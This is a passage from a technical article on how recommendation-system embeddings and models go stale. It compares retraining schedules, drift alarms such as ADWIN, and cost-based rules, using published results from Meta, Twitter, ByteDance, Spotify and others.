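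Zheng and colleagues tested this with normalized entropy, the model's log loss divided by the log loss of always predicting the average rate. Lower is better, and Meta regards a change of 0.02% as significant. With three codes per ad, using rows only for complete codes lowered normalized entropy by 0.028% on the training data, while the prefix scheme lowered it by 0.141%. With six codes, the prefix scheme lowered it by 0.215%.

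They also tried three ways of representing the ad in a simplified ranking model, which they trained on four days of data and tested on the first six hours of the next day.

| Ads in the test | Random hashing | A separate row for each ad | Semantic ID | Change from hashing to Semantic ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most-shown 0.1% | 0.80105 | 0.80101 | 0.80108 | 0.00% |
| Ads absent from the training data | 0.83524 | 0.83453 | 0.83180 | −0.41% |
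| All ads | 0.82663 | 0.82645 | 0.82621 | −0.05% |

Nearly all the benefit went to new and rarely shown ads. Popular ads had enough data of their own, so they gained nothing from sharing. Giving each ad a separate row avoids collisions, but that is not enough, because an ad that was absent from training then gets a random, untrained vector.

Semantic IDs also made old data more useful. Training on 20 days of data instead of four lowered normalized entropy by 0.23% with Semantic IDs and by 0.18% with random hashing. This fits the idea that the codes keep their meaning when the ads change, though the difference is small.

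In Meta's live system, the new features improved the company's main performance measure for ads by 0.15%. Zheng and colleagues do not name the measure. As at Twitter, the features were added to a model that already had many others, so the gain combines the effects of stability and of extra information about content.

Meta trained the codebooks on three months of ads and then froze them for live use, so the stable code space is itself a fixed feature. The vectors in the ranking model's table can still change, so the model can learn that interest in pizza has fallen. But a new kind of product has to share the codes of the old products it most resembles. Zheng and colleagues expect the codes to stay useful as long as the broad categories do, but they did not compare old codebooks with new ones.

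### Content or behavior

The codes also depend on the embedding they are made from. Engineers at Spotify considered making codes for artists from listeners' behavior instead of from the music. *A Unified Language Model for Large Scale Search, Recommendation, and Reasoning* (De Nadai, D'Amico and colleagues, 2026) describes an embedding that places artists close together if they often appear on the same playlists. The engineers listed the 50 nearest neighbors of each of one million randomly chosen artists, and repeated this over three weeks.

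The median Jaccard overlap between an artist's old and new neighbors was 0.59, so about 37 of the 50 neighbors stayed the same. For the least stable tenth of artists, the overlap was 0.37, or about 27 of 50. An artist whose neighbors change this much could receive a different code within weeks, even though the music hasn't changed.

Part of this change may be noise, because two training runs on the same playlists can produce somewhat different neighbors. De Nadai and colleagues do not report how much two such runs differ. That difference would have provided a baseline, like the random halves used to correct the overlap of hashtag lists.

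They chose codes based on content for their language model, which recommends music, podcasts and audiobooks. With codes based on behavior, the model found the right artist among its first ten suggestions 25.6% less often. Instability may not be the cause, since the two embeddings also contain different information. Codes based on content also work for an item nobody has played yet. The model can still learn from listeners' behavior, because their listening histories are part of its input.

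### Batch and real-time updates

Many platforms still use embeddings based on behavior, for which update speed matters most when an item is new. ShareChat, an Indian social media company, receives about two million new posts a day. *Monitoring the Evolution of Behavioural Embeddings in Social Media Recommendation* (Saket, Jeunen and Kalim, 2024) compares two ways of updating the embeddings of the company's short videos. In batch mode, the system collected views, likes and other reactions for six hours before updating the embeddings, while in real-time mode it updated them incrementally after every interaction.

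Saket and colleagues measured how many views a video needed before its vector came within a cosine distance of 0.5 of its final position. This took about 10,000 views in batch mode and 2,000 in real time. Further views hardly moved the vector after about 3,500 views in batch mode and 1,500 in real time. They call this second result three times faster, but the figures give a factor of 2.3.

Some of this difference comes directly from the six-hour wait. With any learning method, a video that gets 1,000 views an hour collects 6,000 before its next batch update. The comparison also includes only videos that eventually reached 100,000 views, so it does not show how either method handles the many videos that never become popular.

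Among videos with up to 5,000 views, those with real-time embeddings also had higher rates of clicks and successful plays from viewers. Batch updates favored videos that were already popular. The system ranks videos by the dot product of the user's and the video's vectors, so a longer vector can raise a video's score even if its direction stays the same. In batch mode, the vectors of heavily viewed videos grew up to five times as long as those of rarely viewed ones, and popular posts received more than 60% of all views.

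### Why a new embedding can break an old model

All of these methods change the numbers that other models receive, and a full retraining can change the whole coordinate system.

Suppose the January embedding places #recipe at (1, 0) and #election at (0, 1). A predictor has learned the weights (2, −1), so it gives #recipe a score of 2, which the function σ turns into a probability of 88%. In June the team retrains the embedding, which now places #recipe at (0, 1) and #election at (−1, 0). This is the January embedding turned by 90 degrees, so the distance between the two hashtags and every other comparison between them stay the same. But the old predictor now gives #recipe a score of −1, or a probability of 27%.

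Training does not prevent such a rotation, because the formula in Twitter's pipeline depends only on dot products, which stay the same if all the vectors rotate together. The embedding's final orientation therefore depends partly on the random starting values. The benchmarks would not reveal the problem, because Twitter fits a new simple model for each test or compares the vectors with each other. A search for similar items fails in the same way if it compares new user vectors with old post vectors.

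The simplest protection is versioning. The platform publishes the June embedding next to the January one, and each predictor keeps using the version it was trained on until its team refits it. Twitter's feature store published each new version with its own benchmark scores. Users folded in later also need the matrix from the correct version. However, the platform has to keep computing and storing the old embedding until the last team has switched.

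Alignment turns the new embedding back to match the old one. Amba Hombaiah and colleagues describe a common method, orthogonal Procrustes, which preserves the similarities between items by allowing only rotations and reflections. If N and O contain the new and old vectors of the items in both versions, the method finds the orthogonal matrix Q that makes NQ as close as possible to O. If the singular value decomposition of NᵀO is AΣBᵀ, then Q = ABᵀ. In the example, Q turns everything back by 90 degrees, and #recipe returns to (1, 0).

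The system applies the same rotation to items that are new in June, so an old predictor can use their vectors too. If #eagles has moved from the bird words to the football words, it stays there after alignment, and the predictor can apply what it learned from football posts. But real embeddings rarely differ only by a rotation, and the remaining difference can still cause errors in a predictor that hasn't been refitted.

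Backward-compatible training deals with the problem while the new embedding is being made. Engineers add a second term to the training loss:

total loss = loss on the new data + λ × loss of the old predictor on the new vectors.

The second term penalizes vectors that would cause the old predictor to make errors. A large λ protects the models already in use but limits how much the new embedding can improve. Continuing to train the old embedding, as Amba Hombaiah and colleagues did, also tends to keep the coordinates similar, but doesn't guarantee it. In the system they propose, engineers therefore retrain the model on the task after every update, before deploying it.

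Compatibility matters even more for Semantic IDs. If engineers retrain the codebooks, code 17 may change from meaning food to meaning cars, and every row starting with 17 in the ranking model's table will have the wrong meaning. De Nadai and colleagues note that unstable codes could require frequent retraining of both the codebooks and the language model that uses them, unless engineers find a way to anchor the codes.

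Replacing an embedding can change a model's predictions even if the team refits the predictor. The share of predictions that change is called downstream instability. The overall score can stay the same even when many predictions change. For example, if two versions of a yes-or-no classifier are each right in 90% of cases but never get the same case wrong, they disagree in 20% of cases.

Zheng and colleagues measured a related instability at Meta. When an advertiser uploads an exact copy of an ad, random hashing gives the copy a different vector, and the model may predict a different response to it. Adding Semantic IDs reduced the average difference between predictions for such pairs by 43%. The test shows how much predictions can depend on an arbitrary choice of vector, but it compared two copies of an ad in one model, not two versions of an embedding. The overlap of 0.59 at Spotify compares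 different dates, but it measures changes in the embedding, not in the predictions.

### X's recommender in 2026

X has since moved away from the kind of system that Shiebler and colleagues described. In January 2026, it published the code of its "For You" feed and said it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, now predicts users' actions from what they recently liked, replied to and shared.

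This removes some of the fixed features that can go stale. It also keeps user representations current, much as folding in does. The system fetches a user's recent activity for each request, so a new like can affect the feed without retraining.

Learned features can still go stale. The code X updated in May looks up embeddings with several hash functions. Two items that share a slot under one function will usually have different slots under another, so the model can often tell them apart. But the slots still change meaning as new posts replace old ones. X has not published a comparison of how quickly the old and new systems lose accuracy.

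Many rules also remain. The system removes duplicates, posts over a certain age and posts the user has already seen. It lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow.

According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, the January release left out the training data, the trained model, and the weights for combining the predicted actions into a score. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X added the working weights on August 13, and that one of them makes copying a post's link worth 40 times as much as a like.

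People at X appear to adjust the weights by hand. The weight for a predicted "not interested" response went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who follows the code releases. The first two changes, to −47.52 and −52.272, each increased the weight's magnitude by exactly 10%, which training would be unlikely to produce. Such changes alter the ranking even if the model's predictions stay the same.

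X trains the production model continuously on live data, so its predictions can change between code releases while the published code stays the same. In January, Elon Musk promised a new code release every four weeks, with notes on what had changed, but the release dates do not show how often X retrains the model.

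## Choosing how often to retrain

In 2020, Twitter published figures on how fast its model for ranking home timeline posts lost accuracy. Its engineers compared versions trained one, two, three and four days before the test day. They scored each version by relative cross-entropy, where higher is better.

| Age of the model | Relative cross-entropy | Drop from the day before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 39.12 | – |
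| 2 days | 38.84 | 0.28 |
| 3 days | 38.82 | 0.02 |
| 4 days | 38.81 | 0.01 |

About 90% of the measured decline came with the second day. All four versions were tested on the same day, so a harder test day can't explain this. Log loss rose by only about 0.5% between the first day and the fourth. Twitter gives no margins of error, so the last two declines may be noise. The figures end at four days, so they can't show whether a slower decline continues for weeks.

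If the pattern is real, Twitter would have gained almost nothing by replacing a four-day-old model with a three-day-old one. The gain would have come from getting a new model into service within about a day, instead of the roughly one week it took at the time.

### Waiting for labels

Much of that week went into preparing the data. Twitter's old pipeline collected features and engagements in large batches and joined them afterwards. The new one joins them as they arrive. Confluent's *Building a Machine Learning Logging Pipeline with Kafka Streams at Twitter*, an article by one of the Twitter engineers, describes the procedure:

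1. When a server shows a post, the pipeline stores a record of it and opens a join window for that post alone.
2. If the user engages with the post during the window, the pipeline matches the engagement to the record but holds on to both.
3. When the window closes, the pipeline releases the record together with its engagements. If there are none, the record becomes a negative example.

Holding back the matches in step 2 keeps the examples in the order in which users saw the posts. Otherwise, liked posts would reach the training system well before ignored posts from the same hour, and a model trained on the stream in that order would learn from a distorted sample. The pipeline also discards many examples before attaching the full set of features, because joining those features to every example would take too much memory.

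The change cut the refresh time from seven days to about one. Waiting for labels limits how much further it can fall. Twitter planned to train the model every hour, starting each time from the previous model's weights, but if the join window lasted 24 hours, the newest complete example would still be at least a day old.

A shorter window for collecting labels gives newer data but more wrong labels. Suppose users eventually engage with 10% of posts, and 80% of those engagements come within an hour. With a one-hour window, the recorded engagement rate would be 8%, and the model would learn to underestimate engagement by a fifth.

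Some labels take far longer to arrive. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommendation system at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in which a user may buy an item days after seeing it. The features of every item that users might still buy would not fit in memory, so the system moves older features to disk and looks them up there if a user buys the item.

### A simple rule for the interval

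More frequent retraining keeps the model fresher but costs more. Let C be the cost of one retraining, τ the number of days between retrainings, and d the refresh latency in days. Assume that the cost of staleness grows steadily, by r dollars per day for each day of the data's age. While a model is in service, the age of its newest training data rises from d to d + τ days, so the average age is d + τ/2. The average daily cost is therefore

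C/τ + r(d + τ/2).

The first term falls as the interval grows, and the second rises. Setting the derivative, −C/τ² + r/2, to zero gives the best interval:

τ = √(2C/r).

Suppose one retraining costs $100, and each additional day of age costs $50 a day. The best interval is √(200/50) = 2 days.

| Interval | Retraining cost per day | Staleness cost per day, without latency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
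| 1 day | $100 | $25 | $125 |
| 2 days | $50 | $50 | $100 |
| 4 days | $25 | $100 | $125 |
| 7 days | $14 | $175 | $189 |

The total changes slowly near the best interval. An interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the total by 25%. Because the formula takes a square root, an estimate of r that is wrong by a factor of four changes the interval by a factor of two, so it raises the total by no more than that 25%.

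Latency adds rd to the cost of every schedule, so it doesn't affect the best interval. It can still matter more than the schedule. Cutting the latency from five days to one would save $200 a day in this example, while switching from a weekly schedule to the best one would save only $89.

The costs of retraining and of staleness are both hard to estimate. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) counts energy use among the costs of retraining and dissatisfied customers among those of staleness. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) add to the retraining costs the work of collecting and cleaning data, the experts needed to deploy and maintain the model, and the risk of introducing a new version. They also point out that a company usually has no more than 10 to 20 past models and datasets from which to estimate how fast performance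 falls.

Regol and colleagues state the problem without assuming steady decay. Suppose a model makes N predictions in each of T periods, each error costs e, and retraining costs c. If the company retrains k times, the total cost is

eN × (αk + the sum of the error rates in all T periods), where α = c/(eN).

The best schedule provably never has more than T − √(α/L) retrainings, where L is a limit on how much the error rates of models from consecutive periods can differ on the same data.

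Suppose a model makes 100,000 predictions a day and each error costs one cent, so that eN is $1,000. If retraining costs $100, α is 0.1. If L is 0.001, √(α/L) is 10, so the company should not retrain over a 10-day horizon. Over 30 days the limit is 20 retrainings, which is too loose to be very useful. If the error rate rises by 0.001 for each day of the model's age, r is $1 and the square-root rule gives an interval of 14 days, or one or two retrainings over the 30 days.

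### When the loss levels off

The square-root rule fails if most of the damage happens early, as in Twitter's figures. For example, at an invented price of $10 a day for each 0.01 points of relative cross-entropy, a two-day-old model costs $280 a day more than a one-day-old one, a three-day-old model $300 more and a four-day-old model $310 more. The table shows the average daily cost of retraining and staleness together, assuming that the extra cost stays at $310 from then on and that each new model is one day old when it enters service.

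| Cost of one retraining | Every day | Every 2 days | Every 7 days | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | $190 | $274 | $310 |
| $300 | $300 | $290 | $303 | $310 |
| $500 | $500 | $390 | $331 | $310 |

Compared with leaving the old model in place, a new model saves $310 on its first day, $30 on its second and $10 on its third. Retraining again on the second day raises that day's saving from $30 to $310, so daily retraining is best if each retraining costs less than $280. If it costs between $280 and $350, a longer interval, such as two days, is best. If it costs more than $350, the total a new model saves over the three days, retraining never pays for itself.

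If a new model is already four days old when it enters service, it is no better than the model it replaces, so daily retraining would cost $100 or more a day and gain nothing. Twitter therefore had to reduce the time its pipeline took before more frequent retraining could help.

"Never" is the best choice in the table only because the invented cost stops rising. Language models trained on tweets keep getting worse over many months, so a real team would still have to retrain eventually. Its two reasonable options might be to retrain daily or every few months, with little reason to choose a schedule in between.

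Other systems lose accuracy more evenly. In *X-split Argus*, Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) tested a fixed model that predicts clicks in online ad auctions, with gaps of zero to four days between its training data and the test day. They compared it with the production system on each day, which removes much of the effect of some days being harder to predict. The fixed model's advantage in normalized entropy shrank almost linearly, by about 0.05 percentage points per day. The square-root rule suits a system like this, at least for intervals of a few days.

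The model's performance declined even though the researchers kept updating users' histories and the embeddings computed from them. On the main test, it had beaten the previous production model by 0.81%. If the decline continued at the same rate, the model would lose that advantage in about 16 days, but four days of data are too few to establish that it would.

### Sudden events and returning seasons

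Models can also go stale in jumps. Suppose that once every 20 days on average, an event makes the current model $1,000 a day worse until engineers retrain it on newer data. A model with data *a* days old has missed an average of *a*/20 such events, so its expected staleness cost is $50*a* per day. This matches the steady-decay example, so the best fixed retraining interval is again two days.

Retraining every two days is more wasteful than it looks from the average. Nine out of ten retrainings would follow two days without an event, and when an event did occur, the team would still wait for the next scheduled date. This is the main argument for retraining only when an alarm goes off.

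Some events end before a retrained model can be deployed. Meta gives the example of someone watching a live football game who wants to see other fans' posts about an exciting moment right away. If interest lasts two hours and the refresh latency is a day, hardly anyone will still be looking for those posts when the new model is deployed. Only much lower latency, or features that update with each user's latest activity, can help.

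An older model can be better than a newer one when conditions return to normal. Suppose users' habits change during a holiday week. A model trained the week before does badly during the holiday but recovers afterwards. A model trained on holiday data may enter service just as the holiday ends and do worse than the model it replaced. The square-root rule can't represent this because it assumes that a newer model is always better. For changes that follow the calendar, a team can plan extra retrainings around the start and end of the season, and compare each new model with the old one on the latest labeled data before switching.

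### How often large platforms update

*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) is an early published comparison of retraining schedules. Facebook predicted ad clicks with a combination of decision trees and logistic regression. Training the model daily instead of weekly lowered its normalized entropy by about 1%.

Some updates now take only seconds. *Memory Layer* (2026) describes a recommendation system that used to look up item embeddings in a separate cache. For media less than 15 minutes old, only 10–20% of lookups found an embedding there. The system now stores the embeddings in the model and sends changes to the serving machines every 15 seconds.

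The table compares these reports with those from other platforms.

| System | Date | Reported cadence or delay |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook ads | 2014 | Daily training better than weekly |
| Twitter's home timeline | 2020 | About 1 day from data to new model, previously 7 days |
| ByteDance's Monolith | 2022 | Updates to changed embeddings every few minutes |
| Meta's recommendation models | 2021–2022 | 3–6 hours to deliver an update |
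| Meta's recommendation models | 2022–2023 | 10–30 minutes |
| Meta's recommendation models | 2024–2025 | About 1 minute |
| Ad ranker of Ploshkin and colleagues | 2026 | Daily training, with data 1–2 days old in service |
| Item embeddings in *Memory Layer* | 2026 | About 20 seconds, previously about 5 minutes |

The figures don't all measure the same thing. Twitter's figure starts from when the system logs the data, while Meta's account covers only the steps after training. A model that updates every minute can also be learning from labels that are hours old.

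Meta shortened the delay in updating its deployed models by no longer requiring all parts of a model to come from the same version. At first, its serving machines loaded a complete new copy every few hours and stopped answering requests while loading it. Engineers then found that many models predicted just as well with a mixture of old and new parts, so they began sending only the changes, every 15 minutes. Since 2024, the training system has sent each part as soon as it changes.

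Despite the trend, not every model needs updates every minute. Meta notes that an hour is fresh enough for some of its models. It also reports that fresher models can significantly improve user engagement, but gives no figures for the gain from updating every minute instead of every ten.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, measured the benefit of updates within a single hour by comparing a model updated every ten minutes with one that received no updates. Without updates, average AUC was 1.29% lower on data from ByteDance, and 0.19% and 2.24% lower on two public advertising datasets. The loss was almost 12 times as large on one public dataset as on the other, which is a good reason to measure decay on one's own data before copying another company's update schedule.

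Yu and colleagues also show why very large models are hard to update often. At ByteDance, more than 10% of the embedding parameters change within ten minutes. If the model takes up 200 terabytes, sending a tenth of it over a connection of 100 gigabits per second takes more than 26 minutes. With an update every ten minutes, two more would be due before the first arrived. In one simulation with updates every five minutes, sending an hour's worth of updates took more than an hour.

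The square-root formula does not include this limit because it treats C as fixed and assumes any interval is possible. Meta lets its teams send only the most important 10% of parameters. Yu and colleagues avoid most of the transfer by training small corrections on the serving machines.

### Evidence for retraining less often

In some applications, retraining rarely reduces accuracy only a little. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting*, tested ten kinds of forecasting model on the sales of individual products. The data included 28,298 daily sales series from Walmart and 15,053 weekly series from 46 retailers. For the daily data, Zanotti tried ten retraining schedules, from weekly to never, and ran each test over a full year so that the result would not depend on a single season.

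With one exception, the models predicted sales about equally well at every retraining interval on the daily data. On the weekly data, many did slightly better when retrained less often. Going a year without retraining raised the error by less than 5%.

Retailers also need to know how uncertain a forecast is, for example to decide how much spare stock to keep. Retraining less often worsened these forecasts of the likely range more than it worsened single-value forecasts. On the daily data, they became steadily worse as the time between retrainings grew, by up to 5 or 6%, although the difference was not statistically significant for gaps of up to a month or two. Retraining monthly instead of weekly often reduced computing time by 75%, and not retraining at all reduced it by about 90%.

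*Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) extends the comparison to stability, or how little the forecasts for a given date change from one update to the next. Retraining less often preserved both accuracy and stability, and in some cases never retraining gave the most stable forecasts.

These results fit the retail data but don't carry over easily to a social network. Zanotti attributes them to stable demand, without strong trends or concept drift. The experiment also excluded recent launches, the retail counterpart of new hashtags, by requiring at least two years of daily sales or three years of weekly sales. Many of the models also receive recent sales and moving averages as inputs. If a product's sales double, those inputs rise, and even an old model can raise its forecast.

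The estimated savings also leave out the cost of any errors caused by not retraining. For a company of about Walmart's size, Zanotti estimates that skipping retraining would cut the average computing cost of the daily forecasts from about $750,000 to almost $250,000. At that scale, missing or unsold stock from slightly worse forecasts could easily cost more than the roughly $500,000 saved.

Saving energy is another reason to retrain less often. In *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025) measured the energy used by models that predict failures of hard disks and computing jobs, using data from Backblaze, Google and Alibaba. Retraining only when a detector found a change in the data used up to 40% less energy than retraining on a fixed schedule. The saving depended heavily on the detector, which uses energy itself and triggers unnecessary retraining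 if it is too sensitive.

Labeling adds to the cost in this field because engineers may have to investigate each case by hand to find out whether and why something failed. On a social network, users supply the labels by liking or ignoring posts, so C can be much lower relative to the number of examples.

The share of computing that goes into training also varies between systems. In Zanotti's forecasting systems, training accounts for most of the computing needed to produce a forecast, so retraining half as often saves a large part of it. Ploshkin and colleagues report that their ad ranker, which answers roughly a hundred thousand requests per second, uses much less computing for daily training than for answering requests. Retraining it less often would therefore save little.

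### Separate schedules for features and predictor

The square-root rule also applies to each part of a system separately, if the parts can change independently and their staleness costs add up. If a part costs Cᵢ to update and its staleness cost grows by rᵢ per day, its best update interval is √(2Cᵢ/rᵢ) days.

In Yandex's ad system, letting the stored user embeddings age by a day did about four times as much harm as letting the encoder that produces them age by a day. If retraining the encoder costs 100 times as much as recomputing the embeddings, the best interval between retrainings is √(100 × 4) = 20 times the best interval between embedding updates. If the embeddings were best updated daily, the encoder would need retraining about every 20 days.

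Ovchinnikov and colleagues update user embeddings separately from training the encoder. Their system recomputes a user's embedding whenever that user clicks an ad, and recomputes the rest once a week. This keeps active users' embeddings fresh without recomputing everyone's each day. Training the encoder is a much larger job, and its first stage alone takes about two days on 64 graphics processors.

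The stored embeddings usually lack the last two days of activity, because collecting and cleaning the logs takes about a day, and computing and distributing the embeddings takes another. During training, the encoder therefore receives only events more than two days older than the ad to be scored, so that the predictor learns how useful an embedding of that age is.

Which part of a model should change faster depends on the system. In Facebook's 2014 model, decision trees turned raw inputs into features for a logistic regression. The trees were slow to build, so the engineers proposed retraining them every day or two, while the regression could be updated almost immediately after new clicks. At ByteDance, the features change faster than the rest of the model. Liu, Zou and colleagues send out new embeddings every few minutes but update the dense weights less often, and they saw no noticeable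 loss from using new embeddings with older weights. The embedding updates are small because only a small share of users and items are active within a few minutes, whereas the dense weights are trained on all the data and change slowly.

Separate schedules are harder to keep when each new encoder requires retraining the predictor. In a practical schedule, the encoder's retraining interval is a multiple of the predictor's. If the predictor is due every week and the encoder every four weeks, each new encoder can enter service with a predictor that the team would have retrained that week anyway.

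## Retraining on a schedule, on an alarm, or continuously

A team that retrains its model on a fixed schedule wastes money when nothing has changed and responds late to changes that happen between runs. It can instead retrain when an alarm goes off, or adjust the model slightly after every example.

### How the policies work

On a fixed schedule, the system retrains every few days or after a set number of examples. It needs labels to train on, but not to decide when to train.

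An error-threshold alarm watches the model's recent mistakes:

1. When a label arrives, the system records a 1 if the prediction was wrong and a 0 if it was right.
2. It averages the most recent of these errors, for example the last 200.
3. If the average is above a threshold, it retrains.

A change detector looks for a change in the error rate instead of a fixed level. A common one is ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007:

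1. The system adds each new error to a window.
2. It tries different ways of splitting the window into an older part with n₀ errors and a newer part with n₁.
3. If the average errors of the two parts differ by more than a limit ε, it reports a change and drops the oldest errors.
4. Otherwise it keeps them all, so the window grows as long as nothing changes.

In the original version, the limit is

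ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / 2m),

where n = n₀ + n₁, 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁, and δ controls how often false alarms occur. With δ = 0.002 and 250 errors in each part, ε is 0.235, so the error rate has to change by 23.5 percentage points. With 5,000 errors in each part, a change of 5.8 points is enough.

Both alarms depend on timely labels. With a 24-hour join window, an event that harms the engagement classifier this morning will not fully show in its recorded errors until tomorrow. An alarm on the features needs no labels, but a shift in the features does not show that the predictions have become worse.

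### A test with a limited number of retrainings

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared these policies in 3,933 simulated runs. Each synthetic stream had 10,000 examples, and the relation between features and label changed halfway through. The change was abrupt, gradual (spread over 1,000 examples) or recurring (back and forth every 1,000 examples).

Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times. A new model entered service 11, 105 or 520 examples after retraining began. Until then the old model kept making predictions, and no other retraining could start.

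The table shows the average accuracy after the change when the model stayed frozen between retrainings.

| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 0.703 | 0.712 | 0.560 |
| Error threshold | 0.618 | 0.614 | 0.601 |
| ADWIN | 0.614 | 0.552 | 0.578 |
| Never retrained | 0.489 | 0.501 | 0.525 |

The schedule beat both alarms by a statistically significant margin under abrupt and gradual drift. Under recurring drift, the alarms did slightly better, probably because they tended to go off soon after each switch, but that difference was not statistically significant.

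The schedule also did best on two real datasets. On LUFlow, which contains records of harmless and malicious network traffic, the schedule reached 0.884 after abrupt drift, the error threshold 0.780 and ADWIN 0.618. On LendingClub, where models predict which loans will default, the averages over all kinds of drift were closer, at 0.704, 0.667 and 0.692 in the same order. These results are weaker evidence, because Dasari had only three versions of each real stream and added artificial drift to them.

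### Why the alarms did worse

The error threshold triggered most of its allowed retrainings too early. When new models entered service quickly, it triggered an average of 11.7 retrainings before the change and none after it. That was all it was allowed, since the limits of 5, 10 and 20 retrainings average 11.7.

Random variation can explain many of these false alarms. The threshold was an error rate of 27%, and the normal rate before the change was 23.8%. In a window of 200 examples, chance gives the measured rate a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Roughly one in seven of the 25 separate windows in the first half of the stream would therefore exceed the threshold without any drift.

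Longer delays happened to reduce this problem. With the delay of 520 examples, the error threshold's accuracy after abrupt drift rose from 0.493 to 0.717, because a retraining already under way blocked further false alarms. A minimum wait between retrainings would probably have a similar effect without slowing deployment.

ADWIN had the opposite problem and often failed to react. Under gradual drift it used only 30% of its budget, probably because its threshold was too high. Dasari set the window size to 500 errors, so with an even split the formula required the error rate to rise by about 23.5 points to trigger an alarm. The frozen model's error rate rose by about 27 points in total, which was barely enough when the rise was abrupt. Under gradual drift the rise was spread over 1,000 examples, so neighboring blocks of 250 differed by only about 7 points.

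Latency also blocked useful retrainings. With a budget of 20, the schedule called for retraining every 500 examples, but at the longest of the three delays each retraining took 520 examples. The system therefore skipped every second scheduled retraining. ADWIN was affected more, using only 23% of its budget at that delay.

False alarms are unusually harmful in this experiment because the number of retrainings is strictly capped. Once the alarm-based method has used its last retraining, the model can't be updated for the rest of the stream, whereas the schedule always has about half its retrainings left when the change comes. A company that pays for each retraining would lose money on false alarms but could still respond to the real change.

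### Updating the model after every example

Dasari repeated the comparison with incremental updates, in which the model learns from each example as soon as its label arrives. The model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature x by a weight w, adds the results and turns the sum into a probability p. Each update changes the weights by

w ← w + η(y − p)x,

where y is the label and η is a small step size. Suppose the engagement classifier gives posts with #eagles a 20% chance of engagement. With x = 1 and η = 0.05, the hashtag's weight falls by 0.01 when a user ignores such a post and rises by 0.04 when a user engages. If only 5% now engage, the weight falls on average until the prediction is about 5%.

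With these updates, the choice of retraining policy made almost no difference. The table shows accuracy after the change, averaged over all three kinds of drift.

| Data | Frozen model, schedule | Incremental updates, schedule | Incremental updates, never retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.658 | 0.771 | 0.774 |
| LUFlow | 0.844 | 0.957 | 0.960 |
| LendingClub | 0.704 | 0.702 | 0.715 |

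None of the 54 comparisons between policies showed a difference of at least two percentage points, the threshold for practical importance. On the loan data, full retraining made results slightly worse, because each new model learned from a small set of recent examples and lost what the old one had learned.

The comparison favors incremental updates because they didn't count toward the budget, so the incrementally updated model could change after every example while the frozen model could change at most 20 times. Labels also arrived immediately, but on a social network the updates would have to wait for them. The results may not apply to large neural networks, for which a small update and full retraining can produce very different models.

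Incremental updates also leave fixed features, such as January's hashtag list, unchanged, so they cannot close the feature gap.

### A shift that did no consistent harm

Before the experiment, Dasari screened five real datasets and rejected three. One contained 590,000 card transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Between its earlier and later halves, 190 of the 428 features shifted (p-values below 0.001), yet a fraud model's performance did not fall consistently. An alarm based on the features would have triggered retraining without good reason.

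An alarm based on errors also worked badly on this dataset. Because fraud was rare, the error rate fluctuated widely, and in 51 of 54 test settings ADWIN used up its whole budget on false alarms before the midpoint.

Screening out such data makes policies easier to compare, since they can differ only if retraining matters. But it also means the study's real streams are ones where a frozen model was known to fail, so they provide little evidence of how often a live model needs retraining at all.

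### Forecasting whether retraining will pay

Even a real drop in accuracy is not always worth fixing. A simple alarm retrains whether that costs ten dollars or a million. Regol and colleagues replace the alarm with a forecast of what each choice will cost:

1. From past models and datasets, the system fits a linear regression that predicts the error rate of a model trained in one period and used in another. The inputs are the two periods, the gap between them and measures of how far the data has shifted.
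2. It turns each prediction into a probability distribution to represent its uncertainty.
3. It uses these distributions to estimate the total future cost of retraining now and of keeping the current model. Both totals include errors and any later retraining.
4. It retrains if

Q(cost of retraining now) < Q(cost of keeping the model),

where Q is the 95th percentile, a cost that the forecast gives only a 5% chance of exceeding.

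Using a high percentile guards against uncertain forecasts. Suppose keeping the model has a median cost of 3.0 and a 95th percentile of 3.2. Retraining has a lower median of 2.8 but a higher 95th percentile of 3.3, because nobody has yet seen how the new model performs. The rule compares the 95th percentiles and keeps the old model, whereas comparing medians would replace it.

Regol and colleagues tested the rule on seven datasets, over a range of retraining costs. It had the lowest total cost on six of them. On the seventh, on flight delays, an earlier cost-based method called CARA did slightly better. Compared with the next best method, the rule cut costs by 18% on wildlife photos and 5% on electricity prices, but by less than 1% on two sets of online reviews.

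The table shows results for predicting whether electricity prices in New South Wales, Australia, will rise or fall. One unit of cost equals getting every prediction in a period wrong, and retraining counts as either 0.9 or 0.1 units.

| Policy | Retrainings at 0.9 | Total cost | Retrainings at 0.1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting rule | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| ADWIN with δ = 5% | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
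| Schedule chosen from past data | 1.0 | 3.34 | 1.0 | 2.54 |
| Best choice in hindsight | 0.0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

ADWIN retrained equally often at both prices, because its decision doesn't depend on price. The forecasting rule almost never retrained when retraining was expensive. When retraining was cheap, the rule retrained more often than the other methods, but less than half the optimal number of times.

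In contrast to Dasari's results, ADWIN had a lower overall cost than the fixed schedule on six of the seven datasets, though most of the differences were small. Two of the main reasons the alarms failed in Dasari's study, a hard cap on retraining and a deployment delay, were absent from this experiment.

The forecasting rule needs a history of models and their later performance, and most of the tests used about seven earlier periods. *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes a related approach that uses recent forecast errors to learn when performance is about to get worse, and retrains then.

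### An alarm with a budget

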